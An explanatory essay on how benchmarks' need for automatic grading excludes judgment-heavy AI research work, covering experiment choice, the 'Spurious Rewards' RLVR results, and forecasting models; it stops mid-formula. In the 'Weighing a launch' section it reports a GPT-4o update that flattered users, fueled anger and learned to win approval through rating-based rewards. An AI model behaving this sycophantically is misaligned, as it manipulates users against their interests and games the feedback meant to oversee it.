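# How the need for automatic grading keeps judgment-heavy research work out of AI benchmarks

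## Automatic grading and the argument that it filters research work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to measure and compare AI systems. Early benchmarks for language models consisted mostly of questions with known answers. Many newer ones test agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools such as a command line or a web browser, so that they can act, see the result and choose the next action. A growing number of benchmarks cover machine learning research, the work of designing, training and testing AI models. Their scores matter outside the field because, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, forecasts of explosive AI progress depend on agents automating AI research.

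Most of these benchmarks use an automatic grader, a program that scores submissions without human judgment, for example by running tests or computing a metric. Many benchmark builders include a task only if an automatic grader can score it. Critics of this gradability requirement argue that it keeps a large and important part of research out of the benchmarks.

### From instructions to a score

Take a simple task: train a small language model until its loss falls below 3.0. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the loss measures how poorly those probabilities fit real text. For a text of N tokens,

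L = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

so a model that gives high probability to the tokens that actually occur has a low loss. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3.0 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 5%.

The task's author writes instructions that give the target, a time limit, such as eight hours, and the rules. The author also sets up an environment, which is a computer with one graphics processor, a working but mediocre training script and a body of training text. The agent reads the instructions, edits the script, runs it, looks at the loss and tries something else. When time runs out, its last saved model is the submission. The grader is a program of perhaps thirty lines that loads that model and computes L on text the agent has never seen. It records 1 if L is below 3.0 and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to read the agent's code or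 decide whether its idea was interesting.

Some real tasks are much like this one. Kirgis and colleagues list Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly revises the training code of a small model against a fixed loss or efficiency objective. They also list a search by the company Prime Intellect over ways to train the small model NanoGPT, where the grader measures training speed and model quality.

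Human experts and LLM judges, which are language models that score another system's work, can also do the grading. Both often use a rubric, a written list of criteria that are sometimes weighted. Authors disagree about whether an LLM judge counts as automatic. Kirgis and colleagues classify some benchmarks with LLM judges as automatically verifiable tasks. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) distinguishes code-based from model-based graders. The distinction is worth keeping because, by Anthropic's account, a model-based grader can give different verdicts on the same work and its accuracy depends on calibration against human graders, so it still relies indirectly on human judgment.

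### Why builders want a program to do the grading

Much of the appeal of automatic grading is that it saves time and labor. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do unaided, notes in its *Research Update* (2025) that tests are reusable, run quickly and need no manual review. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To estimate it, METR runs every task six times, for about 1,000 runs per model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, those runs could in theory finish in about a day, but broken infrastructure and checks for cheating, which do involve people, extend this to at least one or two weeks. If an expert had to spend an hour reading each run, grading a single model would take about six months of full-time work. When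 Kirgis and colleagues had experts grade research papers that agents had written, the reviews took days, and the team could study only two research questions.

Repetition matters, including for ranking, because an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, recommend giving agents a small number of long, messy, real-world tasks and having people assess their performance by reading the logs. They concede that such evaluations cannot cleanly rank models, since the variation between runs can exceed the difference between agents. They also concede that a benchmark gives a research community a shared target, which the statistician David Donoho has called the "secret sauce" of machine learning's empirical success.

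Reviewers also disagree with each other. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. As Kirgis and colleagues summarize the results, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Using a program to compute a loss avoids this problem. Anthropic therefore advises developers to automate grading where they can, and to prefer many automatically graded questions to a few graded by hand.

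Automatic graders are also used in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader marks the attempts, and the training procedure makes the successful behavior more likely. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, equates being able to verify solutions with being able to build a training environment, and infers that AI is easiest to train on tasks that are easiest to verify. METR (2026) acknowledges, in a note on the limits of its time horizons, that anything a program can grade can also become training material. Work that a program cannot grade may therefore be missing from benchmarks and scarce in training for the same reason.

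### The argument in steps

Critics accept the advantages of automatic grading. Their objection concerns the choice of tasks:

1. A benchmark needs a success criterion that its author fixes before any system attempts the task.
2. Under the gradability requirement, a program must be able to apply that criterion to whatever a system submits.
3. Some research work has no criterion of that kind.
4. Benchmark builders therefore leave that work out.
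5. A benchmark score consequently gives no direct evidence of how well an AI system does that work.

Benchmark builders endorse the first steps of this argument. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on benchmarks for tool-using agents, makes automatic checking part of the definition of a valid task and contrasts it with reliance on subjective judgment. Under a related rule in Anthropic's guide, which applies even when people do the grading, two domain experts should independently reach the same verdict on a submission, and the task needs refinement if they would not. The rule is sensible because ambiguity in a task adds noise to the score, but it also means that any question on which competent researchers disagree counts as a defective task.

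*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for a rigorous test of an agent. Success at the task must be equivalent to having the capability of interest, and a passing grade must be equivalent to success at the task. An automatic grader helps to meet the second condition. Critics complain that builders meet it by choosing tasks on which success is a poor measure of the capability. Passing the loss task, for example, is excellent evidence that an agent can lower a loss, but much weaker evidence that it can do research.

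The conclusion is limited to direct evidence because benchmarks could still provide indirect evidence about research work that they don't test. The research institute Epoch AI points out in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) that scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly, even across nominally different domains. If one general ability explains this correlation, a high score on gradable research tasks would predict something about performance on other research tasks. But Epoch AI treats it as an open question how far skill from reinforcement learning carries over to tasks that are harder to verify.

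Kirgis and colleagues argue that agents cannot use hill-climbing (improving a number by small repeated steps) to choose candidate hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognize that an approach has failed. Several of them also wrote the paper on open-world evaluations, and they disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement of AI is imminent. There is less reason to suspect METR of that leaning, since people who expect rapid progress often cite its time-horizon graph. METR makes the same point about its own tasks, which have success criteria that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve measures of success that no algorithm can score. *Benchmarking Real Work* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives this as its strongest reason for discounting time-horizon trends. It says that all existing evaluations "undersample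 fuzziness", where a task is fuzzy if its goal is unclear or its success is hard to check.

### What defeats a grader

The whole argument depends on step 3. Three properties of an outcome can prevent a program from scoring it, and work whose outcome has any of them is judgment-heavy.

Informed people may disagree about whether the same research result is a success. For example, they may disagree about whether a set of failed experiments shows that a method cannot work or only that nobody has yet tried it properly. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks checks from strongest to weakest, starting with formal proof verifiers, followed by executable tests, physical experiments, human judgment and a model's own opinion. Evaluators can check objectively whether code runs, but they have no such check for novelty or interest, so they fall back on human judgment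 or a model's opinion.

The outcome may be delayed. It may take several years to learn whether a research direction deserved a year of a team's effort. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, another LessWrong essay, reports a common argument about research taste, the skill of choosing which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. According to this argument, even peer reviewers often cannot tell how much an idea will matter, and this becomes clear only with time. Delay is ordinary outside research too. In interviews for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a team with an AI agent for insurance said it learned of the agent's mistakes only through later financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. Coding agents were a rare exception because compilers and test suites give quick feedback.

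An outcome may also have conflicting objectives, as when a change to a model makes it more accurate but slower and more expensive to run. A program can measure accuracy, speed and cost, but deciding how much of one to trade for another takes judgment. Software work also has multiple objectives, on a smaller scale. METR counts a code contribution as ready to merge only if its function, tests, documentation, formatting and general quality are all acceptable.

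### Dropped tasks and trimmed tasks

One way a benchmark can lose judgment-heavy work is by dropping whole tasks. *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark of desktop computer use, excluded 17 generated tasks because each had at least one success criterion that its hard-coded checkers could not fully verify, often because success depended on how something looked on the screen. The tasks were left out of every reported result and kept for separate analysis. They are not research tasks, but the case is unusually clear because the reason for excluding them was recorded. Where no reason is recorded, a kind of work may be missing for reasons other than grading. Epoch AI names two other obstacles to benchmarks of AI research: realistic experiments need expensive computing, and the most consequential research happens inside companies that outsiders cannot observe.

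The other way is to trim the task by making the difficult decisions beforehand, so that what remains has a checkable answer. In the loss task, somebody had already decided that loss was the right thing to measure, that this text was the right data, that 3.0 was a meaningful threshold and that eight hours was a reasonable budget. In a real project those choices might take up most of the thinking, but the benchmark gives them as instructions. SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, is trimmed too. Its scientists split each problem into subproblems, so, as *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out, the results test whether a system can carry out a given breakdown, not whether it can invent one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved 4.6% of SciCode's main problems in the standard setting and 12.3% when the scientists also supplied the relevant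 background. That comparison concerns knowledge more than judgment, but it shows how strongly a score can depend on what the task's author has already done.

Trimming is the harder of the two to notice because a trimmed task keeps its name. A benchmark may contain tasks labeled experiment design or research extension even though the instructions supply the hypothesis, the dataset and the measure of success. Readers can only tell what such a task tests by listing the decisions the agent no longer has to make.

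### Can the work not be graded, or does it only cost more?

Authors who make the argument do not always say how strong a claim they intend. The strong claim is that judgment-heavy work cannot be graded at all. The weak claim is that people can grade it, but doing so takes more resources, so benchmark builders rarely include it. Kapoor and colleagues use the language of the strong claim when they write of capabilities that automated benchmarks "structurally cannot reach". METR is more careful and makes the weak claim, saying that one cannot "(easily)" write test cases for the quality of documentation. Kirgis and colleagues sound as if they are making the strong claim when they describe what hill-climbing cannot do, but their own study relied on experts who did grade open-ended research, which took days.

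That study refutes the strong claim in its most general form. It does not refute the narrower claim that no program can do the grading, whose truth depends on how much error evaluators will accept from an LLM judge. OpenAI designed GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, for expert human graders. Kapoor and colleagues note that its results commonly appear as GDPval-AA, in which a language model grades the same kind of output. Evaluators who use GDPval-AA have accepted a cheaper and less certain grader for tasks that are no easier to verify than before.

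The three properties also differ in how far money helps. Where experts disagree, a larger panel gives a steadier average, though it costs many times more than a script. Where goals compete, someone can set the weights in advance and have a program calculate the score, but this removes the decision about how to weigh the goals. Delay best supports the strong claim, because no amount of money can make next year's outcome available today, and an evaluator who cannot wait has to use past decisions or rely on a prediction. In a comment on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a LessWrong post that objects to treating all such tasks as one kind, a reader concludes that tasks that are merely expensive to verify will probably be automated much sooner than the others.

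## Research decisions that a program cannot easily grade

AI researchers' descriptions of their own work show where an automatic grader would have trouble. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) reported hour-long interviews he conducted for Epoch AI with eight researchers and engineers. Four had helped develop large language models, in company labs or on open-source projects. The others worked on new model designs, on improving models after their main training, or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

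Owen describes research as a loop in which people create hypotheses, design experiments, run them and analyze the results, and often go back a step when something unexpected happens. He divides the loop into eight kinds of work and summarizes what the interviewees thought about automating each.

| Kind of work | Example | Automating it |
|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Choosing a research direction | Harder |
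| Detailed planning | Turning an idea into experiments, setting priorities | Unclear |
| Prototype engineering | Writing the first working version of an experiment | Easier |
| Performance engineering | Making a working system faster | Unclear |
| Debugging | Finding and fixing the cause of an error | Easier |
| Organizing large training runs | Allocating computing power among jobs | Unclear |
| Monitoring training runs | Watching the logs for problems | Easier |
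| Analyzing results | Judging whether results confirm a hypothesis | Harder |

The interviews' forecasts are now out of date. All eight interviewees expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging. The two most optimistic thought that by then agents would write code and run experiments from a researcher's plain-language description. Just over two years later, in September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

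Owen asked what would be hard to automate, not what is hard to grade. Performance engineering, for example, has an uncertain place in his table even though a program can easily measure speed. But the two kinds of work in the "harder" rows are also awkward to grade, as the interviewees' ideas for testing them show. For high-level planning, they suggested asking an agent to improve a key metric in a large project by any means. For analyzing results, they suggested giving it data from finished experiments and asking for a scaling law, a formula that predicts how performance changes with the size of a model or its training. A program could score both tasks, but only because the evaluator has already done part of the work by choosing the metric or the experiments.

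Later accounts divide the work in a similar way. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two said that AI systems can already produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part is telling the good ones from the bad. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers the same summer and found that they handed over work they could easily check and kept most decisions that called for "taste" or knowledge of the organization. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines research, as opposed to engineering, as deciding which experiments to run, what their results mean and which ideas to try next.

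OpenAI similarly said in its September statement that people at the company still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI also sorted the output of its coding agents by type of work, using a classification from Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Every category had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the tokens. That fraction could stay tiny even if agents made many of the plans, because a decision may take one sentence and the code that carries it out may take thousands of lines.

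AI research has many clear measures of success, but in each of the decisions below, the difficulty lay in what the measure left open. Some people doubt that such decisions stand in the way of automation. One professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed pictured automated research as an enormous search through possible settings, guided by the model's performance, and saw no obstacle to it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that AI may automate AI research before most other work, partly because the field has "many clear measures of success".

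### Choosing what to try next

Suppose a team is training a language model and has ten ideas for improving it, such as changing the mix of training text or how the model's layers connect. Testing one idea takes all of the team's machines for a week, and the machines are free for two weeks. The team therefore has to choose one of 45 possible pairs of ideas. It has some evidence, such as its earlier runs, other groups' papers, and theories about why the current model falls short.

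Two weeks later, the team knows that idea A lowered the loss by 1% and idea B did nothing. Whether it chose well is another matter. Write vᵢ for the improvement that idea i would bring, and S for the pair of ideas that the team tried. A natural measure of a bad choice is its regret, the gap between the best idea available and the best idea tried:

R = max(v₁, …, v₁₀) − max(vᵢ for i in S)

The last term is 1%, but the term before it depends on eight experiments that the team never ran. If none of them would have lowered the loss by more than 1%, the team could not have chosen better and the regret is zero. If one of them would have lowered it by 5%, the team missed most of the available gain. The team's logs would be identical in both cases, so a program could not calculate the regret from them.

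A PhD student told Field and colleagues that many research ideas are mediocre and a few matter a great deal. The student said that even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out those few.

An evaluator with more money could run all ten experiments, at five times the cost. That would grade only one choice, and the result of a single choice depends heavily on luck. Someone who picks two of the ten ideas at random will include the best one 20% of the time, and at least one of the best three 53% of the time. Suppose a researcher with good taste includes the best idea 40% of the time. The evaluator would need about 35 such choices, or 350 experiments, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this researcher from random picking at the usual 5% significance level.

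One of the ten experiments might have no chance of lowering the loss but still be useful because it would show whether the model is limited by too little data or too few parameters, which would let the team drop half of its other ideas. An automatic grader that scores experiments by how much they lower the loss would give this one no credit.

Teams test ideas on small models because large ones cost too much, but the results do not always carry over. One of Owen's interviewees described training methods that had never worked on small models but now worked on large ones. If idea A's 1% improvement disappears in a model a hundred times larger, while idea B starts to help there, an evaluator who ran all ten small experiments would still have the wrong answer key. The team may find out months later, when it trains the large model, and if that model includes several changes at once, the team may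 never learn which of them helped. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), benchmark results leave out real-world bottlenecks such as the long time it takes to learn whether an algorithmic improvement actually improved a model.

The choice can still be tested. Research-taste tests such as *TasteVal* (2026) use specially created problems to compare a model's proposed experiments with those of experts. An evaluator has to arrange this comparison because ordinary research doesn't reveal the eight other outcomes.

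### Deciding whether a result is real

By mid-2025, several papers had reported that reinforcement learning could make language models much better at mathematics with very few or no correct answers to learn from. Many relied on Qwen2.5-Math, a family of open models with extra training in mathematics. Anyone who read these papers or got a similar result had to decide whether the new training methods really worked.

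Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by training the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math with ordinary RLVR, which rewards only correct answers. They then repeated the training with rewards that were less and less related to correctness. They measured the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems on which the model scored 49.4% before this training.

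| Reward | What earns it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Rewarding the model at random raised its score nearly three quarters as much as rewarding it for correct answers. The automatic grader marked the answers correctly, and the model did solve far more problems than before, but the score didn't show why. A researcher who tried a plausible new reward and saw a 20-point gain could easily have attributed the gain to the reward's design.

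Shao and colleagues ran several checks to explain their results. They repeated the training on models from other families, Llama and OLMo, which improved little with the spurious rewards or got worse. They also tried newer problems. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, whose questions postdate all the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

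They then looked at how the model solved the problems. Before the training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and these answers were right much more often than the others. After training with random rewards, the share rose as high as 95.6%. So the team made the original model, without the training, begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python," and its score rose by 15 points. The same opening lowered one Llama model's score by 21.6 points. Much of the apparent learning seems to have been the model making more use of a method it already had and was good at.

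Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards on a model's habits to clipping, a safeguard that limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Without clipping, random rewards should strengthen any habit as often as they weaken it, and the effects should cancel out. By their analysis, clipping acts unevenly and strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. When they removed it, the reliable gain disappeared, and separate runs drifted up or down by chance.

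Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found evidence for another explanation, that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's original training data had included the benchmark problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. It reproduced none of the problems from a benchmark released later. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems.

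They also point out that the base model started with a markedly lower score when its prompt used the official chat format, so some of the later gain only made up for a bad prompt. Shao and colleagues had noticed a similar effect. In their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, with no training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who reviewed this and similar claims, argue that reinforcement learning should at least improve scores more than better prompting does.

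Researchers still disagree about the causes. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the role of memorized problems because the training data it used was not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that random rewards can also bring out useful behavior in OLMo and Llama models, depending on the prompt. In October 2026, sixteen months after the first version of *Spurious Rewards*, the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) listed clipping, memorized problems and the strength of the original model as competing explanations, and judged the question open.

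With hindsight, most of the checks are easy to automate. Shao and colleagues reran two published methods on other model families and found that gains which looked strong on Qwen models often failed to appear. A benchmark could hand an agent a suspicious result and give it credit for trying a second model family, a newer test and a random reward as a control. But it could not reproduce the position of a researcher who has a good score and no particular reason to doubt it. Nathan Lambert, one of Shao's co-authors, recalls in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that something about experiments on Qwen models had "always seemed a bit off", which is too vague to turn into a test. Grading the agent's conclusions would also be difficult. An evaluator could safely mark an agent wrong for claiming that the random reward taught the model mathematics, but would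 have to take sides in an unresolved dispute to grade its explanation of the gain.

Negative results are also hard to judge. One of Owen's interviewees imagined asking an agent to try a new model architecture and hearing that the architecture had failed. That result might only mean that the agent had made a mistake.

### Weighing a launch

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI could see by April 27 that something was wrong, and it began withdrawing the update the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A longer OpenAI post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what the company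 had known before the launch.

The company had three main kinds of evidence about the model's behavior. Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve launches measured sycophancy. It had also run an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Experienced staff had also talked to the model, a step known internally as a "vibe check", and some of them said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy.

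OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers" even though its numbers were good. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

A weighted score would not have settled the matter, because choosing the weights was the decision OpenAI faced. Weighting each signal by the number of people behind it would have made the testers' doubts count for almost nothing. The good numbers were also less independent of the model's training than they appeared. Among other changes, the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of ratings, so the trial partly measured how well the model had learned to win approval.

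In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may enjoy flattery on the first day but be worse off for it after three months, and a brief trial would miss the later harm.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception or unreliability, as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for users and said that hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision. The new tests can catch sycophancy if it recurs, but OpenAI still depends on people to notice faults that nobody has thought to measure, and it concedes that its evaluations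 "won't catch everything".

The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks (Willison, 2025). His criticism is fair, but the case only partly supports relying on human judgment. People gave the approval that misled OpenAI, people decided to trust it, and the testers who sensed a problem did not identify it. It is also a single case. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, and it does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. Without that number, nobody can say how much weight their unease deserved. The number would be hard to collect, because a company that holds back an update never finds out whether the testers were right.

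### How often people face such decisions, and how well AI would make them

Neither the interviews nor the case histories show how common these decisions are. Six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed that planning and forming hypotheses were extremely important, but they described this work as taking little time of its own, while engineering and debugging took a great deal. One said that choosing a topic was "such high leverage" because a poor choice affects the rest of the project. Judgment-heavy work could therefore take up little of researchers' time and still determine how useful the rest of their work is. Owen considered the interviewees' time estimates rough and proposed recording researchers' screens to get better ones. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and had to rely on the 25 who accepted. Epoch AI has since listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far current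 systems automate each one, but it describes the ratings as quite subjective.

The two cases are also unusual. Shao and colleagues set out to produce a result that looked absurd. OpenAI published its account because the launch had gone badly, whereas nobody writes a post-mortem of a sound result that a colleague checked and accepted in an afternoon.

The fact that people keep a decision for themselves also doesn't show that an AI system would make it badly. A company may want a person to be accountable for a launch however good its models are. Habits also change quickly. Many of the Anthropic employees called the line between what they delegated and what they kept a "moving target", and the share of their use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, devoted to designing and planning code had risen from 1% to 10% in six months. OpenAI reports how often its agents succeed at researchers'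 tasks, but only for tasks where it could find a ground-truth outcome, and a choice between ten experiments seldom produces such an outcome.

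## What the exclusion does to a score and to forecasts based on it

A benchmark that leaves out part of research can still report an accurate score for the part it tests. How much that score misleads about research as a whole depends on how much is missing and how well AI systems do the missing part. A simple model shows how these two factors combine.

Let g be the share of research tasks that an automatic grader can score, p an AI system's success rate on those tasks, and q its success rate on the rest. The system's true success rate on research as a whole is

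T = gp + (1 − g)q

Under the gradability requirement, a benchmark reports p, so it overstates the true rate by

p − T = (1 − g)(p − q)

Nobody has good measurements of g or q for AI research, so these numbers are only illustrative. With g = 0.6, p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, the benchmark score is 80%. The true rate is 0.48 + 0.12, or 60%, so the score is 20 points too high.

The exclusion does no harm if a program can grade all the work, or if the system does equally well on both kinds. If q is higher than p, the benchmark understates the system's ability. A company that only wants an agent to speed up its training code can also ignore q. But the exclusion can make rankings wrong. A second system with p = 0.75 and q = 0.5 has a true rate of 65%, higher than the first system's 60%, but the benchmark would rank it lower.

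Forecasts depend more on how a score changes than on its level. Suppose p, q or both rise by 15 points over the next year.

| | p (benchmark score) | q | True rate | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 30% | 60% | 20 points |
| Both rise | 95% | 45% | 75% | 20 points |
| Only p rises | 95% | 30% | 69% | 26 points |
| Only q rises | 80% | 45% | 66% | 14 points |

If both rise by the same amount, the score's level is wrong but its gain is accurate. If only p rises, the benchmark shows a gain of 15 points when the true gain is 9. The benchmark can also understate improvement, because a system that improves only at ungradable work shows no gain. This becomes more likely as p approaches 100% and has little room left to rise.

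Averaging also treats tasks as separate, whereas one bad decision can spoil a whole research project. If a project has three gradable steps and two ungradable ones, and fails if any step fails, the system's chance of success is 0.8³ × 0.3², or about 5%. Someone who assumed the benchmark's 80% at every step would predict 33%. Researchers can often notice a bad step and repair it, so the real gap is probably smaller, but a low q can still hurt a project much more than one would expect from the average.

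### Training on what benchmarks can test

There is good reason to expect p to exceed q, because RLVR, like benchmarks, depends on automatic graders. According to *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, this is the standard explanation for the gap between AI systems' engineering and research abilities.

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes as a "law" that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. It ties this to five properties of the task: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, a machine can check many at once, the check closely tracks quality, and it can rank solutions rather than just pass or fail them. Speed matters because training consists of many small updates, each of which needs scores. A grader that takes five seconds per attempt can score about 17,000 attempts a day, while an expert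 might need two days to review one paper.

Wei adds that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties. He argues that the law is plausible because most benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has solved them. The lack of other kinds of benchmarks weakens this evidence. If benchmark builders leave out tasks that are hard to verify, there is little record of how quickly AI has improved on those tasks to use as a comparison.

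The share of gradable work isn't fixed, either. Wei points out that people can make a task easier to verify by first writing, for example, an answer key for a mathematics problem or a thorough set of tests for a program. Sometimes a high score is also the goal itself. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions by guessing and checking, can work on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones. A better arrangement is valuable even if the skill used to find it doesn't carry over to other problems.

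*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) looked for a recent speed-up in four measures of AI progress and found strong evidence of one in three: an index that combines many benchmarks, METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. On these three, scores rose roughly two to three times faster among reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, than among other models. Developers began using more reinforcement learning at about the same time. But Epoch AI warns that the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can easily check the answers, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

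The fourth measure, based on a set of machine learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Gradability alone doesn't explain this, since a program grades WeirdML too. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. If so, a system can also lag on gradable tasks that differ from the ones it practiced on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

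### Extending the curve

Many forecasts of automated AI research start from METR's time horizons. In 2025, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* used them to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning a system that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extended METR's trend. In June 2026, Anthropic extended the trend again and suggested that in 2027 AI systems could handle tasks that take a person weeks.

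Time horizons can follow patterns similar to the model's two cases, where p and q rise together or only p rises. Suppose an AI system's time horizon on judgment-heavy work is a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks. If both double every four months, judgment-heavy work stays about 13 months behind, and a forecaster can add that delay. If the horizon on judgment-heavy work doubles every eight months while the other still doubles every four, the gap grows from tenfold to eightyfold in two years. METR has seen similar trends on its messier and tidier tasks, but all of those tasks were gradable.

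Forecasters have also been too cautious about gradable work. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes its author's forecast that the best time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Early that year, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Anyone who makes this mistake should raise their forecast for p, but how much they should raise their forecast for q depends on how closely the two are linked.

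Forecasters can make separate predictions for easily graded tasks and for AI research as a whole. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that, by the end of 2026, AIs would have time horizons of years to decades on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. It put the chance of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15% in an earlier estimate. The forecaster took progress on gradable work as strong evidence about the rest, but still thought full automation by that date unlikely.

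### What a partial speed-up is worth

Agents can accelerate research without doing all of it. Suppose a project takes a year, and agents do a share g of the work s times as fast as people while people do the rest at their usual pace. Here g is a share of working time, which may differ from the share of tasks. The project now takes (1 − g) + g/s years, so research is faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − g) + g/s)

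This is Amdahl's law, from computing. With g = 0.6 and a hundredfold speed-up, the project takes 0.406 years and research goes about 2.5 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could make research only 2.5 times as fast, because people would still need 0.4 years for their part.

| Share of time that agents speed up | Agents 10 times as fast | Agents 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
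| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, also use a hundredfold speed-up to illustrate the law. They expect agents to make rapid progress on narrow, verifiable work, such as making existing AI systems more efficient, but don't think such work will lead to explosive progress or to broad recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that produces better AI systems. They add that there may be further bottlenecks, possibly including some nobody has noticed because something else is currently holding progress back.

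They apply Amdahl's law conditionally, and would expect dramatic returns from better AI if the remaining bottlenecks are easy to remove. They also co-wrote the study by Kirgis and colleagues, who admit that they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. Without that number, readers can't tell from the table whether to expect a 2.5-fold or 50-fold speed-up.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) supports part of their view. It describes a possible acceleration in which AI gets better at improving algorithms while its broader abilities, and the economy, do not speed up. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI algorithms. The strength of the feedback is

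E = a + bc

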